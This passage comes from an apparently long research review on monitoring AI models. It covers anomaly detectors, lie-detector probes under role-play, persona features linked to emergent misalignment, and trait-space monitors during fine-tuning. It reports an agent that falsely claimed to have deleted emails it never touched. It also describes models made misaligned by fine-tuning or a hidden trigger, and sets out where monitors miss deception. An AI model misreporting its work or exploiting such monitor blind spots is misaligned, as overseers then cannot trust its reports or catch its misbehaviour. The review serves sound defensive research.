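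The published rates imply that about half of the tested responses came from attacked agents. If only one response in a thousand came from an attacked agent, just 1.3% to 2.3% of alarms would be correct. Xu and colleagues tested groups of up to 80 agents. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a group of 80 would produce about four false alarms each time every agent answered once.

### One center for different tasks

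The same design does much worse when the tasks differ. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues built a center from 100 normal traces of agents answering common-sense questions. They used it to monitor the two tasks whose centers were farthest from it, then gradually added normal traces from each new task.

| Normal traces in the center (old task + new task) | False-alarm rate, tool-use task | False-alarm rate, memory task |
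|---|---|---|
| 100 + 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 + 50 | 100% | 83% |
| 100 + 100 | 100% | 19% |
| 100 + 150 | 70% | 8% |
| 100 + 200 | 16% | 7% |
| 100 + 300 | 7% | 6% |

With equal amounts of data from both tasks, the detector still flagged every normal trace of the tool-use task. The paper measured false alarms only on the new task. It presents the lower rows as a recovery, but the formula suggests that the detector would get worse on the old task as it improved on the new one.

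Suppose each task's normal responses are tightly clustered, D is the distance between the two clusters, and w is the new task's weight in the center. The new task's responses are then (1 − w)D from the center, and the old task's are wD from it. Both tasks' responses can stay within a threshold τ only if D is less than 2τ, which is 0.24 at the default setting. For the tool-use task, the table implies that D is roughly between 0.24 and 0.36. With 100 old traces and 200 new ones, the old task's responses would be at least 0.16 from the center, so the detector would flag most of them.

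Raising the threshold until it fits both tasks brings masking back. In a sensitivity test, a threshold of 0.16 missed 15% of attacks. Using a separate center for each task avoids this problem, and 50 to 100 traces are enough to build one.

A support agent and a villain in a novel differ in their tasks as well as their instructions, so the results across tasks are probably a better guide to such roles than those for five agents working on one question.

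### Probes that fire on role-play

A probe trained to detect lies might fire when a model plays a character with false beliefs. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes for this in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three open models play 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a British wizard and a medieval physician, and asked each character roughly 100 questions on which its beliefs conflict with reality. For each question, they collected one answer in character and one from the ordinary assistant.

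On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes distinguished the in-character falsehoods from the assistant's true answers with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.94. The researchers count this as success. They define a lie by what the default assistant believes, because a user sees the same false content whatever the reason for it. In a writing app, though, flagging the wizard's lines would be a false alarm. The AUC gives only a rough idea of the false-alarm rate. If both sets of scores followed bell curves with the same spread, an AUC of 0.90 would mean that a threshold flagging 1% of the assistant's true answers would also flag about 30% of the in-character falsehoods.

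The two sets of answers also came from different system prompts, so the probes may not have been detecting falsehood. When the researchers placed both sets under the character's prompt, several probes fell below chance. The AUC of one probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers the question "Did you lie?", dropped from 0.90 to 0.33. This means it tended to rate the character's true statements as less honest than the false ones.

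A further test suggests that the earlier probes had learned to associate dishonesty with disobeying instructions. The researchers wrote questions for which the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, and the exception gave reversed scores in other tests too. When a model assigned the role of a staunch flat-earther makes a true statement, it disobeys the role, so these probes score the statement as dishonest. This makes them poor lie detectors, but a similar signal could help a monitor detect departures from an assigned role.

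von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on data that included cases where the model was told to answer wrongly. Its AUC was 0.98 when the two answers came from different prompts and still 0.98 when they shared one. A probe this consistent would also be the most likely to flag harmless fiction, so an operator would need a separate threshold for fiction or would have to ignore the probe there.

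All the in-character answers in this test were false statements of fact. Nobody appears to have measured whether probes for threats or malice fire when a model writes a convincing kidnapper character.

### An honest denial can look like a lie

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) does report a false-alarm rate, from a related experiment. In it, models played deceptive and honest characters, and the difference in average activations between the two was used as a direction for detecting lies. Some deceptive characters pretended not to know things. The researchers tested the directions on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers by open models. In one of its datasets, the model is asked whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question, and nearly every lie is a false claim of ignorance.

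On Llama 3.3 70B, the threshold was set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. At that threshold, a direction built from the characters who feigned ignorance flagged 88% of the lies. It also flagged 95% of the honest answers in which the model said it didn't know, and none of the honest answers in which it said it knew. The direction was detecting the wording of a denial. A threshold that flags few ordinary answers can therefore still flag nearly all harmless answers of a particular kind.

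A probe trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions made the opposite error. It ranked the lies in this dataset above the honest answers 94% of the time, yet flagged none of the 139 lies at the threshold set on ordinary chat. Al Zami and colleagues tried setting a separate threshold for each dataset, which changed their detectors' balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of honest answers cleared) by a few hundredths at most. With thresholds that flagged 1% of each dataset's own honest answers, their best detector on Llama caught 47% of lies.

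Part of the reason may be that a dataset can be too broad a category for a single threshold. Honest denials make up about 7% of the honest answers on hazardous questions, so a detector that responds to the wording of denials uses up a 1% false-positive allowance on them before it catches many lies. Dividing sessions by role could fail in the same way. A tutor's claims of ignorance might all score high, whether true or false, and a single threshold for all tutor sessions would then miss the false ones.

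Al Zami and colleagues built another direction to separate true denials from false ones. They compared questions the model could answer with questions nobody can, using the same scripted denial as the model's reply to each. On answers with identical wording, this direction had an AUC of 0.79. The character-based directions reached about 0.72, no better than the best of a large set of random directions. The new direction also worked on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma.

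### What a direction measures can depend on the role

The meaning of a high score may change with the persona. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes an experiment by Gilg and colleagues on a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much the model likes a task. In the default assistant, the score was high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. With an evil persona, the score was high for phishing, so the direction tracked the preferences of whichever persona was active. A monitor that treated the assistant's usual range as normal for every persona would misread the evil persona's scores.

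Directions that represent truth can also shift during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) replayed written conversations to a Gemma model, including one in which the assistant comes to describe itself as a god. The model's internal ranking of true and false answers reversed for questions about the conversation's subject but stayed about the same for general questions. A check that uses only general-knowledge questions could therefore miss a change confined to the role-play.

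Probe readings also depend on how the developer creates the role. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) studied characters who hold the false beliefs of their era. With prompts alone, models spoke fluently in character but readily retracted those beliefs under pressure, and truth probes showed a similarly weak commitment. After more extensive character training, Llama 3.3 70B defended the beliefs 62% of the time, and the probes scored them as closer to true for all 15 characters. An operator who replaces a system prompt with a fine-tuned character should therefore rebuild the monitor's baseline, even if the role keeps its name.

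### Which normal turns set the threshold

Probes for agents face the same calibration problem, and a small change in the normal data can greatly alter how much they catch. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or cleaning up an inbox, under pressures that could cause them to mislead the user. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query allowance, deleted nothing and reported that it had deleted every eligible email thread. A language model compared each agent's reports with a record of the agent's actions and labeled the misleading ones.

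The researchers replayed the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. This works even if the agent's own activations are unavailable. But it measures how a second model represents the transcript, so it can't reveal an intention that left no trace in the text.

Zhang and colleagues adapted the method from *Probing the misaligned thinking process of language models* (2026), by Kaiwen Zhou, Constantin Venhoff and others, which monitors misaligned reasoning with probes for specific indicators. They trained three such probes, for explicit falsehoods, concealment and evasive wording, and scored each run by its highest-scoring token.

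| Probe | AUC | Detection at 1% false alarms | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit falsehoods | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| All three combined | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

The first probe was tested on only 37 deceptive runs. It caught 7 at the 1% threshold and 21 at the 2% threshold, so more than a third of the deceptive runs scored between the two. If normal scores follow a bell curve, these thresholds are only 0.27 standard deviations apart. If an operator calibrated the 2% threshold on turns from a role whose normal scores ran 0.27 standard deviations higher, the threshold would rise to the old 1% level, and detection would fall from 57% to 19%.

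The rates in the table also use different units. The detection rate is the share of deceptive runs flagged, while the false-alarm rate is the share of neutral turns flagged. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns, so if false alarms were independent across turns, a 2% rate per turn would flag 28% of honest runs of average length.

That figure is hard to reconcile with the AUC. At the 2% threshold, 43% of deceptive runs score too low to trigger an alarm, and every honest run that does trigger one scores higher than all of them. If the AUC of 0.979 was calculated over runs, then at most about 5% of honest runs can exceed the threshold. Either the false alarms cluster in a few runs, or the neutral turns used for calibration differ from the turns in the honest test runs. An operator would want the false-alarm rate for whole runs, measured separately in each role.

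### Features for misaligned personas

The methods above score individual responses, but activations can also reveal that training has changed a model's persona. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such changes in GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. After fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice, they ran the old and new versions on the same 44 prompts and ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activity had increased.

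The researchers then steered the model by adding each of the top 1,000 features to its activations, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. One of these, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Its activation also distinguished aligned from misaligned models, and sometimes rose before behavioral tests detected a problem.

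This comparison avoids much of the problem of roles because both versions of the model answer the same prompts, so a rise in the feature can't come from a change in traffic. A monitor of live sessions has no such control, and later research suggests that these features also respond to fiction.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, attempts to bypass a model's rules, and role-play, in which the model stops acting as an assistant. It weakened features for refusals and for the assistant's identity. Steering with a single feature made Gemma 3 27B give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. However, only a fifth of the features that the researchers selected by meaning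 caused misalignment when used for steering, and how much fine-tuning had strengthened a feature did not predict this effect.

Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features. They found stories about villains, character descriptions from fan sites, accounts of abuse and sarcastic opinion pieces. A session in which a model writes a convincing villain would plausibly activate the same features. The study did not measure how often this happens, but it would be easy to test with sessions from a writing app.

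Fine-tuning on the human-written documents didn't reliably make the models misaligned, even after the researchers turned the documents into answers to prompts. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers a third of the time. Fine-tuning on new question-and-answer pairs, which a language model wrote from the same material, raised the rate to as much as 10.8%, with only 5% of answers incoherent. Vetter and colleagues suggest that training may attach an existing persona to the assistant instead of teaching a new one. If so, the features could look much the same in a model playing a villain on request and in one whose assistant persona has become villainous, and a monitor would need the assigned role to distinguish them.

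### Seven trait directions or one

A single feature or direction may also be too crude to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested this by tracking seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, while they fine-tuned four small open models. For each trait t, they wrote system prompts that encouraged or discouraged it and took the difference between the average activations as a direction dₜ, scaled to length 1. They saved a copy of the model every ten training steps and measured

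Δsₜ = (h̄_now − h̄_start) · dₜ

where each h̄ is the average over the same 115 neutral prompts. A monitor for each model learned to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven values. The researchers called a copy dangerous if that rate was above 6%.

Most of the movement followed one axis, which explained 78.6% of the variation between training runs. That axis alone was still a poor monitor. The random forest in the table combines many decision trees.

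| Input to the monitor | Prediction method | Dangerous copies missed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven traits | Linear | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| Main axis only | Random forest | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| "Evil" persona direction | Linear | 3.7% | 25.5% |

In one pair of runs, Llama had moved equally far along the main axis, but the rate of misaligned answers was 4.0% in one and 29.2% in the other. The two runs could be distinguished by their scores on the seven traits. The prediction method also mattered, since a linear formula with all seven traits was less accurate overall than a random forest with only the main axis. Fewer traits may be enough, because using only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility (accepting correction) led to the same decisions as using all seven. But the choice of traits mattered, since a monitor using seven directions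 for unrelated qualities, such as humor and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous copies.

The "evil" direction caught nearly all the dangerous copies but also flagged a quarter of the safe ones. A direction with an alarming name doesn't necessarily track misbehavior. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compared two ways of training a model on the same false facts. Of eight persona directions, only sycophancy separated the two on every fact. On three facts, the difference along the "evil" direction was the opposite of what its name suggests.

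Nghiem and colleagues tested whether their monitor was detecting more than ordinary training by fine-tuning models on dangerous and safe answers to the same questions about extreme sports. Training on the safe answers moved Llama 72% as far as training on the dangerous ones, but the monitor predicted only 21% as much misalignment. It flagged 0.9% of the models trained on safe answers and missed 6.2% of those trained on dangerous ones.

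The monitor worked less well on other models and kinds of training. It missed every dangerous copy of a larger Qwen model until the researchers recalibrated it, after which it missed 16.4%. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began. It rarely gave advance warning. Of 24 dangerous runs, it raised an alarm before the model crossed the 6% line in four, at the copy that crossed it in 16, and afterward in four.

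For a model with many roles, the main weakness of this method is that it averages over neutral prompts. A model that misbehaves only when a prompt resembles its bad training data, as in *Conditional misalignment*, might look normal on all 115. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the activations of a model trained to turn evil on a hidden trigger moved sharply along an "evil" direction once the trigger appeared. A developer could therefore run the neutral prompts under each role's system prompt and compare each role with its own starting point. With 30 roles, this would take 3,450 prompts per copy of the model, but it would still need little compute because the method reads activations before the model writes anything.
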